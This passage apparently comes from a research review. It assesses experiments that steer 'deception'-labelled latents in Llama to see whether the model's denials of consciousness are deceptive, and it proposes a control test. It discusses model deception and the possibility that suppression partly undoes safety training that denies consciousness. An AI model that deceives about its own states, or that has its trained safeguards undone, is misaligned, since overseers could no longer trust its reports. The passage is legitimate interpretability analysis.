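| The same steering after three other prompts, including one about consciousness as a concept | No claims of experience in either direction |
| The same steering on violent, sexual, political and other restricted topics | Little or no systematic change |

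The misconceptions test is the best evidence for the labels, since suppression did better than amplification in 28 of 29 categories. However, the test compares suppression with amplification, so amplification may have made the answers worse without suppression making them more honest. A label can also hold for general facts but fail for this question, as "factuality" did for Lampinen and colleagues' direction after a conversation about consciousness.

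The results from the other prompts fit both readings. If the labels are true, perhaps only the focusing prompt gives the model something to report. If they are false, that prompt may bring the model close enough to answering yes that steering can change its answer. The restricted topics make it less likely that suppression weakens the model's safety training in general, but Berg and colleagues accept that it might partly undo the specific training to deny consciousness.

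Joshi and colleagues' argument about steering applies here too. A direction that reliably changes an answer is a means of control, but showing that the model itself uses the direction to represent the labelled concept takes further evidence. Solinsky and Pakhomov's latent 961 had a strong effect when they set it by hand in sentences where the model did not use it. To test the label in Llama, researchers could first measure, without steering, whether the "deception" latents are active when the model denies being conscious after the focusing prompt. They could then compare this with a denial that is certainly honest, such as denying that it ate breakfast this morning. If the latents were equally active on both denials, or if suppressing them made the model claim to have eaten breakfast, "deception" would be the wrong label in this setting.
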